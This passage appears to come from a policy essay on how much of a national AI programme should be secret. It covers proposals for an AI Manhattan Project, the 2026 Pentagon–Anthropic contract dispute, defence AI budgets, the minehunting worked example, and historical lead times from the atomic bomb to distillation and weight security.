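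### What the programme would look like

The commission's version is the least secret, since its recommendation mentions neither a closed site nor classification. It would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and have the defence secretary give a "DX rating" to the things they need. Ball explained in Hyperdimensional that this rating puts the government first in line for anything from Nvidia's chips to electrical transformers, but does not let it seize private property. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

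Aschenbrenner described a programme much closer to the wartime Manhattan Project. The leading companies would merge or form a joint venture, more or less voluntarily, and deal with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. The programme would use every advanced chip it could get. He also wanted allies to take part, as in the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

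According to Harris and Harris, the programme would need new data centres, because several teams studying existing ones had provisionally concluded that these could not be upgraded to the necessary standard. The sites would be far from cities, where they would be harder to watch or infiltrate and an attack would hurt fewer people. Controls on the supply of parts would be as strict as those for fighter jets. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that the programme's electricity use would reveal its existence. The government could conceal the methods, weights and results, but China would know about the project from the start and would probably speed up its own.

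Vetting would cover relatives abroad and past travel, and managers would keep monitoring staff afterwards, including by reviewing their personal phones and laptops. A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of such researchers came from abroad and that many were Chinese nationals, so strict rules would exclude some of the best people. Harris and Harris suggested expanding Limited Access Authorization, which lets the national laboratories hire foreigners for some classified work. Neither they nor Aschenbrenner say much about compartments, but if a ten-minute conversation can reveal how to make a tenfold saving, managers would have to limit who hears each idea, even among cleared staff.

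Harris and Harris proposed that the Department of Energy supervise the programme and the companies do the work. They suggested that overseers talk to the engineers directly, and that nobody use a highly persuasive model alone. They left open how many people should have to approve a major decision. Aschenbrenner, noting that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, wanted the Senate to confirm key officials. He conceded that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

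### Electricity, bombers and money

Ball's main objection in Hyperdimensional was that AI may be more like electricity or the computer than like a bomb. Every modern army depends on electricity for its factories, supply lines and communications, but a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been a strange idea. If AI is like that, a country gains military strength from it mainly by using it widely, and a closed programme hinders wide use.

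Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses would come later. Nuclear power stations followed the bomb, and Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. He also expects developers to release models openly once they are a couple of years out of date. His examples fit technologies with separate military and civilian products, but a model that writes software for the Pentagon can write it for a bank without any redesign, so secrecy would hurt the economy more than it did with bombers. Aschenbrenner says the secrecy will end once the world has stabilised, but he gives no date.

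Cost is also a serious problem. Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected spending on infrastructure in 2025 at $300 billion, most of it for AI. That is nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and about three times the yearly cost of the Manhattan Project scaled to today's economy. Harris and Harris doubted that Congress would pay for the whole programme until it saw something so alarming that it was too late to build a secure one. They proposed letting private investors keep paying for better models and share the profits from any that the programme can sell securely, while the government pays for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. These investors would always have a reason to press for more releases, a pressure that the managers of the Manhattan Project never faced.

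### Secrecy without a national programme

Some reasons for secrecy hold even if the government never takes over frontier research. Armed forces have to hide what they ask a model and the data they give it, such as intercepted messages or the positions of ships. They can do this with a commercial product while the company keeps doing the research. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that a judge in a 2026 lawsuit found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once the government had installed them in national security systems.

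Some findings also help attackers more than anyone else. Harris and Harris warned that a cheap attack could close a data centre for months, but they blacked out the method and randomised the length of the missing passages so that nobody could guess the words. Data centre owners learn that they have a problem and can ask for the details in private. This kind of secrecy covers one technique for as long as it works.

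Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading country might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, for instance by delaying a training run for three months if test results were unclear. Competing companies would struggle to do this because any company that paused alone would fall behind, while a single programme could decide for everybody. Harris and Harris agree that a longer lead gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems, but they think the United States has no lead until it secures its laboratories.

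The programme's leaders would also have to be willing to use up some of their lead by delaying development. In Aschenbrenner's own example, reports that China has stolen the weights arrive just as officials are considering a delay, and he says he isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently. A law requiring all American companies to pause at the same point would allow some of the same delay without classifying anything, though it would do nothing about theft.

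### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a prediction that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked it. He gave enough intermediate dates for people to check the prediction.

His technical forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and in November 2026 Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model. He also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, and in April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could help hackers.

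His political forecasts have a mixed record. He thought Washington would start asking whether it needed an AI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and the commission recommended one in 2024. Officials have become more involved, and the White House ordered classified cyber tests in June 2026. But he also expected the leading companies to merge, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and the core researchers to move to their secure site between late 2026 and 2028. By December 2026 there was no public sign of any of this. If Harris and Harris are right that nobody could hide such a programme, there probably isn't one. In August, Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were instead each preparing to sell shares to the public.

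Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028. He expected the government to react much as it did to Covid in early 2020, when it did very little for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars. Little government action in 2026 is consistent with that pattern, so nobody can fairly call the forecast wrong until the period ends.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the government came closest to taking control of a frontier company's technology during a dispute with Anthropic over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using whatever it bought for any lawful purpose (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's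 chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if he refused, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use the software anyway (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026).

The commission's DX rating comes from the same law, but the power to put government orders first is much milder than the power to make a company drop its terms of use. The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways" and that the answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding.

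On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth carried out the other threat by giving the company a label that the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

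Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. She noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a security risk, and that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one, under a statute that the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted this exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

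As examples of the problem, the government told the appeals judges that Claude had not answered some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explained that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

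Aschenbrenner was right that officials would not let a company decide how the armed forces may use its AI. But they did not need a national programme to prevent this, because another company was ready to sell to them. If the companies merged, the government would lose that alternative, and no separate company would be left to refuse.

The dispute also bears on his trust in the government's chain of command. One judge found that officials had abused their power, and she could stop them partly because the company was free to describe the dispute in public and take it to court. In a classified programme, the terms of use could be secret, and an executive who told reporters about them could go to prison.

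## The case for keeping some parts secret and others open

Hardly anyone in this debate wants total openness or total secrecy. Kantrowitz would have kept the designs of particular decoys secret, and Aschenbrenner expected developers to release models once they were a couple of years out of date. Most proposals would classify some parts of a research programme and leave the others open. Supporters hope to keep the outside criticism and talent that publication attracts while denying rivals the few things that would really help them, but this works only if the parts can be separated.

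### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated six things that an AI developer can be open about: its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. Over the longer term, he thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more because it could narrow the gaps between developers racing to build advanced AI. A leader with rivals close behind may lose the race if it adopts a safety method that slows its work or reduces its system's performance.

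Bostrom's position is almost the reverse of the 1985 directive, which favours open science. He worries about sharing the science itself, because shared science keeps the followers close to the leader.

In *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom's paper, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016) suggested that a developer could publish the code for a system's objective and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without being able to copy the system. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. She admitted that nobody can easily check how much a company is sharing.

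Both proposals are dated. Neither treats model weights as a separate item, although weights are now the most valuable thing to steal. Today's large language models also have no short formula for their goals that a citizen could read. The nearest equivalent is probably a developer's written rules for how its model should behave, which the developer can publish without giving away the model.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, proposed asking of each finding whether publication would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people trying to stop them. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would discover the finding anyway, and on whether defenders can use it. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the maker can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against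 assuming the same about their own work. If a paper explains how to write more convincing fraudulent messages, for example, there is no equivalent of a patch to protect the people who receive them.

The AI systems of 2020 are obsolete, but the test is still useful, and it can give different answers for different parts of one project. However, it leaves out Kantrowitz's concern with what voters need to know, which might include a finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

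### Four designs

The oldest mixed design leaves basic research open and classifies the applications. The Defense Science Board's task force favored roughly this in 1970, with secrecy beginning near design and production. This design suits technologies that take years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, because outsiders can check the science long before anything needs to be secret. In AI that delay can be very short, since a company can try a university group's training method in its next model almost as soon as the paper appears. Companies also do much of the most advanced basic research without publishing it, so a government could follow this design and most frontier research would still be closed.

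Governments can also buy a finished private model and install it on a classified network, which hides their questions and data while the company keeps paying for the research. This is quick and fairly cheap, and it keeps the armed forces close to the frontier of AI. But this approach also makes them dependent on the vendor, as the Pentagon learned when Anthropic refused its terms.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) suggested that governments use open-weight models, because a government that holds the weights can keep running a model whatever happens to the vendor's policies, finances or staff clearances. A company that publishes its weights therefore makes it easier for a government to use the model in secret. Grogan also expected a classified line of AI, built on different data and under different rules, to diverge permanently from commercial AI. The advice about open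 weights assumes that open models are about as good as the best closed ones, which is harder to believe if the November 2026 reports about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are right.

Training a commercial model on classified data is a much bigger step than installing one. The model contains no government secrets when an agency installs it. If the agency then trained it on intercepted messages, officials would have to guard the new weights as closely as the messages, and the company could not take the improved model back to its offices. Each time the company released a better commercial version, the agency would have to repeat the secret training or fall behind.

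A government can also take control of private laboratories gradually. It might begin by requiring companies to report large training runs, then set security standards and post inspectors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. Later it could demand the right to approve training runs or customers, or to appoint directors. This is much easier than buying companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and officials can stop when they have enough control. But Congress may never vote on the whole arrangement or debate how secret it should be. A company that needs official approval for its next model also has good reason not to publish anything that would annoy the officials.

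Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an allied public-private partnership led by the United States. Its members would carry out the largest training runs together, at sites with extensive security controls. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and then fold in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Belfield thought such a partnership could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or by one state. Several governments would know about its work and could object. However, each new member would also give spies another place to steal the model weights.

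Belfield described a form of partial disclosure as part of a separate scheme for regulating data centres. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The scheme assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledged that big algorithmic improvements, or ways to spread training across many sites, would weaken the case for it.

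### What the Pentagon requested, and what Congress approved

The American military mostly uses AI by bringing commercial models into secure facilities. According to MeriTalk, the budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would continue support for GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. It would also pay for many more secure facilities.

The figures in circulation are easy to confuse. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Of this, $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Press reports also mention an "AI Arsenal initiative" costing $29.5 billion, which sounds like a rival figure for the same thing but is the largest part of it. The line items in the Department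 of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) add up as follows:

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Equipment bought by the Office of the Secretary (the AI Arsenal initiative) | 29.5 |
| Operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks | 12.3 |
| Equipment for the same agency | 4.2 |
| **Sovereign AI infrastructure, total** | **46.0** |
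| Other AI and command systems | 12.5 |
| **AI and joint command and control, total** | **58.5** |

The $12.5 billion includes money for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, two existing military systems, according to MeriTalk.

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported that the $29.5 billion would buy hardened data centres accredited to hold the most closely guarded intelligence, and the chips and supercomputers to fill them. The Department of War complained that the armed forces had been buying chips in scattered clusters. It wanted regional computing centres at home and abroad, containerised computers that units could take into the field, and a "strategic training core". The training core suggests that officials intend to train models as well as run them, but they would still depend on companies for the best models.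 The largest cloud companies expected to spend about ten times the cost of the AI Arsenal initiative on infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Congress had approved none of the $46 billion by 5 December 2026. The administration requested all of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reported that the budget line it examined had no regular funding and had received nothing in the two previous years.

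The $350 billion reconciliation package ran into trouble among Republicans. House Republicans proposed a framework with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the budget resolution by two votes. According to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, the Senate had not voted on a resolution before the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January. In November the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said it was uncertain whether his party had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill had probably reached a dead end and talked about finding "different vehicles" for the money (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

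It is unclear whether the regular budget will fund the AI request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the requested reconciliation money into the regular budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the priorities as missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, so the AI data centres were probably not among the items moved. Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026) reports that the House's defence spending bill gained language in June requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases.

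Congress had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began. A stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level (The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*). If the same terms apply to defence equipment, a programme that received nothing last year will receive little or nothing under the stopgap.

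Congress has approved much less than the $46 billion requested. In July 2025 it provided $250 million for AI at Cyber Command, $115 million for AI in nuclear security missions and $150 million for AI models at the Energy Department, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. Together these come to about one per cent of that figure. Because the $46 billion is only a request, it does not prove that America already has a national AI programme.

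### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories do open and secret research at the same sites, often with private partners. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*.

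The laboratories can offer AI companies decades of scientific data and simulations of processes such as nuclear reactions that few others could run. Researchers can train a model on the results, use it to design the next simulation, and retrain it on the output. Congress approved $150 million in 2025 for the laboratories and industry to prepare such data and build models with it.

President Trump expanded this effort in November 2025 with an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and datasets into one platform for training scientific AI models. Outside researchers and companies are supposed to use the platform, so someone must decide which data each may see. Sorting old archives could be slow and expensive, especially where one dataset served both civilian science and weapons work.

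A month later, Congress enacted *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025), a section of the U.S. Code that lets the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. Another agency, or another part of the Energy Department, may still set up a lasting national security AI programme. The weapons laboratories may help with such a programme only if it belongs to an agency outside the department, that agency pays the full cost, and the work does not interfere with their nuclear mission. Harris and Harris wanted the department to supervise a classified national project, so its organisers would have trouble using the weapons laboratories without a change in the law.

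### China's combination

Chinese companies release many of their commercial models openly, but outsiders know far less about China's military work. Grogan lists three families of capable Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which is linked to Tsinghua University. In early 2026, most of the leading open reasoning models came from China.

Outsiders occasionally learn about the military side. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a chatbot for military use. They needed neither a contract with Meta nor espionage to do this. Military researchers can do the same with a Chinese model, train it further on secret data and keep the result to themselves.

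Releasing models while keeping military work secret has attractions for a country trying to catch up. Open models attract foreign users, and releasing them gives away little that American companies don't already have. The valuable secrets are the military data and what the armed forces do with the models. It isn't clear how much of this is a deliberate state plan, though, because Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. Releasing weights also doesn't make the research open, since a company can still withhold the data and many of the methods behind the model.

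### A worked example

Suppose the US Navy pays for a model that uses sonar data to identify mines on the seabed for a ship's crew. A university develops the training method, a company builds the model, and a navy laboratory tests it. The Navy has to decide which parts of the project to keep secret and which to make public.

If the Navy funds AI for hunting mines, it should announce the project's existence and purpose. Other navies hunt mines too, so a rival would learn almost nothing from the announcement, and secrecy would make it harder to recruit people and get outside criticism. The Navy should keep secret which harbours it plans to clear first, because an enemy could use that information to decide where to lay mines.

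The total budget can also be public, because a single figure reveals little and voters can compare it with the results. A breakdown by test site might reveal which harbours the Navy uses for tests, so the Navy should classify the breakdown.

Some of the methods should be published and others kept secret. The university is studying how to train a model from very few examples, since the Navy has few recordings of real mines. Shevlane and Dafoe's test favours publishing this research. Many groups work on the same problem, so rivals would probably solve it soon anyway, and hospitals could use the method to recognise rare diseases in scans. The software that cleans up the raw sonar signal could reveal the sonar's frequencies and range, so the Navy should classify it and have the company or a Navy laboratory write it, leaving the university with no secrets to protect.

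Most of the Navy's sonar recordings of mines should be secret because they show how well the sonar works and which foreign mines the Navy has managed to study. But the Navy could record obsolete practice mines with a commercial sonar and publish those recordings so that outsiders could test their methods on realistic data.

The weights should be secret too, and they are the item most worth stealing. An enemy with a copy could test thousands of mine designs against the model on a computer until it found one the model missed. Publication would do little for defenders, because the Navy can give copies to its allies privately. Secrecy should not end automatically when a new version replaces the old one, because the two may miss the same mines if the Navy trained both on the same recordings.

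The Navy should publish how it tested its mine-detection model and whether the model beat trained sonar operators overall. It should classify the detection rates for each type of mine and depth of water, because an adversary could use them to choose mines and depths that the model is likely to miss. The congressional committees that fund the work need both the published and the classified results.

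Officials will most want secrecy after an accident, when it is least justified. If the model misses a mine during an exercise and a ship is damaged, the Navy should disclose the failure and say whether crews are still using the model. The technical explanation might have to wait until engineers have fixed the fault, but the Navy should set a deadline for releasing it. Otherwise the people who approved the model would also decide when anyone may learn that it failed.

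### Where mixed models go wrong

The minehunting example is simple because the model does one job. A general model that helps naval officers plan an operation may also help a bank write software, and no one can classify only the military part of its weights. It is also hard to keep secret and commercial work apart, since engineers take what they learned on a secret project to their next commercial job. Officials then have to accept the leak or extend their secrecy rules into civilian work.

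According to CSIS, the national laboratories keep classified nuclear systems on isolated networks but often run AI training and data preparation in less restricted areas. CSIS warns that this creates "grey zones" where someone trying to steal a company's model could also pick up intelligence about nuclear work. Officials might mistake commercial espionage for an attempt to scout nuclear systems and retaliate much more strongly.

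Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. The Pentagon's budget is a mild example. The Department of War requested $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and kept the details classified, but an itemised list in the same document places the whole sum under prototypes in a research account called Multi-Domain Joint Operations. Officials chose to publish both, so this wasn't a leak, but readers can now tell that the money is for developing prototypes and which programme will get it. In the minehunting case, an enemy might combine the university's paper, a job advertisement and the budget to work out which foreign mine the Navy had obtained. AI makes this sort of search much easier, because a model can read every public document about a programme.

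Classifying the harmless facts as well is the obvious response, but it makes overclassification worse. Officials may lose their careers for releasing something damaging, but they will probably face no consequences for classifying a document unnecessarily. As US Solicitor General, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any sign that publication had harmed national security, and that officials who classify things worry mainly about embarrassment.

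Either mistake is hard to reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, and officials have little reason to release what they needlessly hid. Mixed programmes can therefore become almost entirely secret without anyone deciding that they should. The 1985 directive offers a partial remedy because it requires agencies to decide whether to classify research before they award a contract. The Navy could do the same for each item in the minehunting project, set an end date for every secret, and explain any later increase in secrecy to someone outside the programme. Secrecy might still spread, but there would be a record of who extended it and why.

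## How long a technical secret lasts

A government that decides item by item what to hide, as the Navy did in the minehunting example, needs some idea of how long each secret will last. Secrecy gives a developer lead time, which is how long it stays ahead of the next group able to do the same thing. A lead can end through leaks, theft or independent discovery, in which a rival reaches the same result by its own work. The atomic bomb is the best documented case.

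### The atomic bomb

Scientists themselves began the secrecy around uranium research. The physicist Enrico Fermi recalled that it "was not started by generals, was not started by security officers" (quoted in Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). He gave most of the credit to his Hungarian colleague Leo Szilard, who early in 1939 had asked the laboratories working on uranium to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that spring it published evidence that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. The Americans then published too. Scientists kept their results secret more consistently only after war broke out. During 1940, Szilard and others withheld papers, and American journals agreed to let a committee of physicists see work on uranium before printing it.

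The most valuable result they held back was probably a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the American measurement showed that graphite would work very well. According to Arvin Quist's history of classification, which Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never had enough of it for the key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

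Some historians think this story is too simple. Another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and army officials seem to have stayed with heavy water partly because very pure graphite looked expensive. Germany also spent far less than the Americans did. Even so, the secret lasted for the whole war, although keeping it took only a few unpublished pages. It lasted because Germany tried to rediscover the fact and failed, which nobody could have planned.

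The Manhattan Project itself was much harder to hide. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The FBI checked their backgrounds, Los Alamos appeared on no maps, and its residents had to report contacts outside their normal circles. Soviet intelligence still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb from 1944 and gave his courier a detailed description of it in June 1945, six weeks before the first test. Compartmentalization did little to stop him because his job let him see most of the design. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, passed on a separate account, so Moscow could check the two against each other.

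American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, from decoded Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950. For more than four years, the officials who planned around the American lead did not know that Moscow had the design.

The government also deliberately published a good deal of information. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials expected scientists to start talking once the war ended and wanted to show them what they could discuss. The Smyth Report described how the project had made plutonium in graphite reactors and separated the explosive form of uranium, but left out implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives until it detonates. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies in Russian. Soviet leaders already knew most of the report's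 contents from their spies, but they could give the published version to thousands of engineers who had no access to stolen documents.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb, a little over four years after the original. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had talked of a lead of up to 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, made the best forecast when they told the secretary of war in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

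Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union range from about one year to three. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. These estimates can't be verified, but in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter than its copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful, which is some evidence for Holloway's dates. If he is right, the American lead would have been six or seven years without spying, instead of four.

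Spying did not save more time because the Soviet Union lacked uranium and production plants more than it lacked designs. In 1945 it had very little uranium, and the roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide its teams found in Germany helped greatly. It then had to build reactors and chemical plants, and its first large plutonium reactor started only in June 1948. British scientists came home from Los Alamos knowing a great deal about the bomb. Britain still took nearly six years to get from the government's decision in January 1947 to a test, though it also spent less.

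### Ideas, skill, weights and chips

To build a plutonium bomb, a country needed ideas, such as squeezing the core evenly from all sides; know-how, such as how to cast explosives precisely enough to do that; and a few kilograms of plutonium. A spy can pass on an idea in an afternoon, but know-how comes mostly from practice, and making plutonium requires factories. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Engineering skill can similarly be compared to bomb-making know-how, though model weights are harder to fit into the comparison.

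| In AI | Nearest atomic counterpart | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | Physics and design principles | Gossip, new staff, papers, its own experiments |
| Engineering skill | Experience of running reactors and casting explosives | Hiring, or long practice |
| Weights | A finished bomb, if thieves could copy one for nothing | Theft of a file |
| Chips | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Purchase, rental, smuggling, its own factories |

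Algorithmic insights probably stay secret for the shortest time. In late 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and explained its methods only in outline. About seven months later a university group in Seattle published a system that was nearly as accurate. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level 130 days later. In both cases, everyone learned from the announcement that the result was possible, which is a large part of the secret, just as they learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

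Engineering skill moves with people, and fewer Chinese researchers have returned to China than some accounts suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That is more reassuring about skill than about insights, since one person can carry an idea that makes training ten times more efficient.

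The atomic comparison fits model weights worst. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, and Soviet engineers then had to make plutonium for it. A thief who copies weights already has the finished product. The files are terabytes in size, but according to AI Frontiers, copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The thief then needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than its developer used to train it. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs between eight and several dozen top-end chips, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Any government could get that many. Stolen weights go out of date, but until then the thief can use them for anything, including research on the next model.

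Chips are the physical constraint on AI development. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14 per cent, using data that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on computing the previous year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. This advantage depends on export controls and how well governments enforce them, and classifying research does nothing to protect it.

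AI secrets can also leak through distillation, which has no atomic counterpart. A developer prompts another company's model and trains its own on the answers, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee in April. All three leading American companies have reported catching rivals doing this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites one campaign of 151 million exchanges with American models, which it attributes to Alibaba. A clearance system would not prevent it, because distillation relies on access that companies sell to customers.

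### An illustration

A simple formula helps to show when security is worth paying for. The figures below are invented. Suppose that leaks happen at a rate of *l* per year, and that each of *n* rivals rediscovers the secret at a rate of *r* per year. If these rates are steady and independent, they add up, and the secret lasts on average

1 / (*l* + *nr*) years.

If a secret leaks on average once every five years (*l* = 0.2) and three rivals would each need about four years to find the answer alone (*r* = 0.25), the rates add up to 0.95 and the secret lasts about 1.05 years. An expensive security programme that halved the leak rate would extend this to about 1.18 years.

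| | One leak every 5 years | One leak every 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals looking for the answer | 1.05 years | 1.18 years |
| No rival able to find it | 5 years | 10 years |

When three rivals are working on the same problem, halving the leaks extends a secret's average life by about six or seven weeks. Even perfect security would raise that average only to 1.33 years, because leaks account for just a fifth of the risk of losing the secret. With no rivals, halving the leaks adds five years. Security therefore helps most with things that others cannot work out for themselves, such as the contents of an intercepted message or the harbours a navy plans to clear first.

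The formula treats the rates of leaks and rediscovery as independent, but a partial leak can speed up rediscovery. It also gives only the time until a rival knows the secret, and the rival may need years more to use it, as the Soviet Union did.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a leak. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the computing advantage of the American laboratories should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cancels about half of it. If distillation is treated as a leak and those figures are put into the formula, leaks and rediscovery contribute equally. Halving distillation would then lengthen the lead from 6.5 months to nearly nine, and stopping it would double the lead. That is a much better return than in the invented example. (It is only a rough use of the formula, because catching up is a gradual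 process and not a sudden event.)

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to hide their models' full reasoning and to screen for bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding ability is hard to protect because many of a model's actions, such as editing files and running tests, take place on the customer's own computer.

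### How well the companies guard their weights

In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more capable groups.
- Level 2: professional hackers who put a modest effort into any one target.
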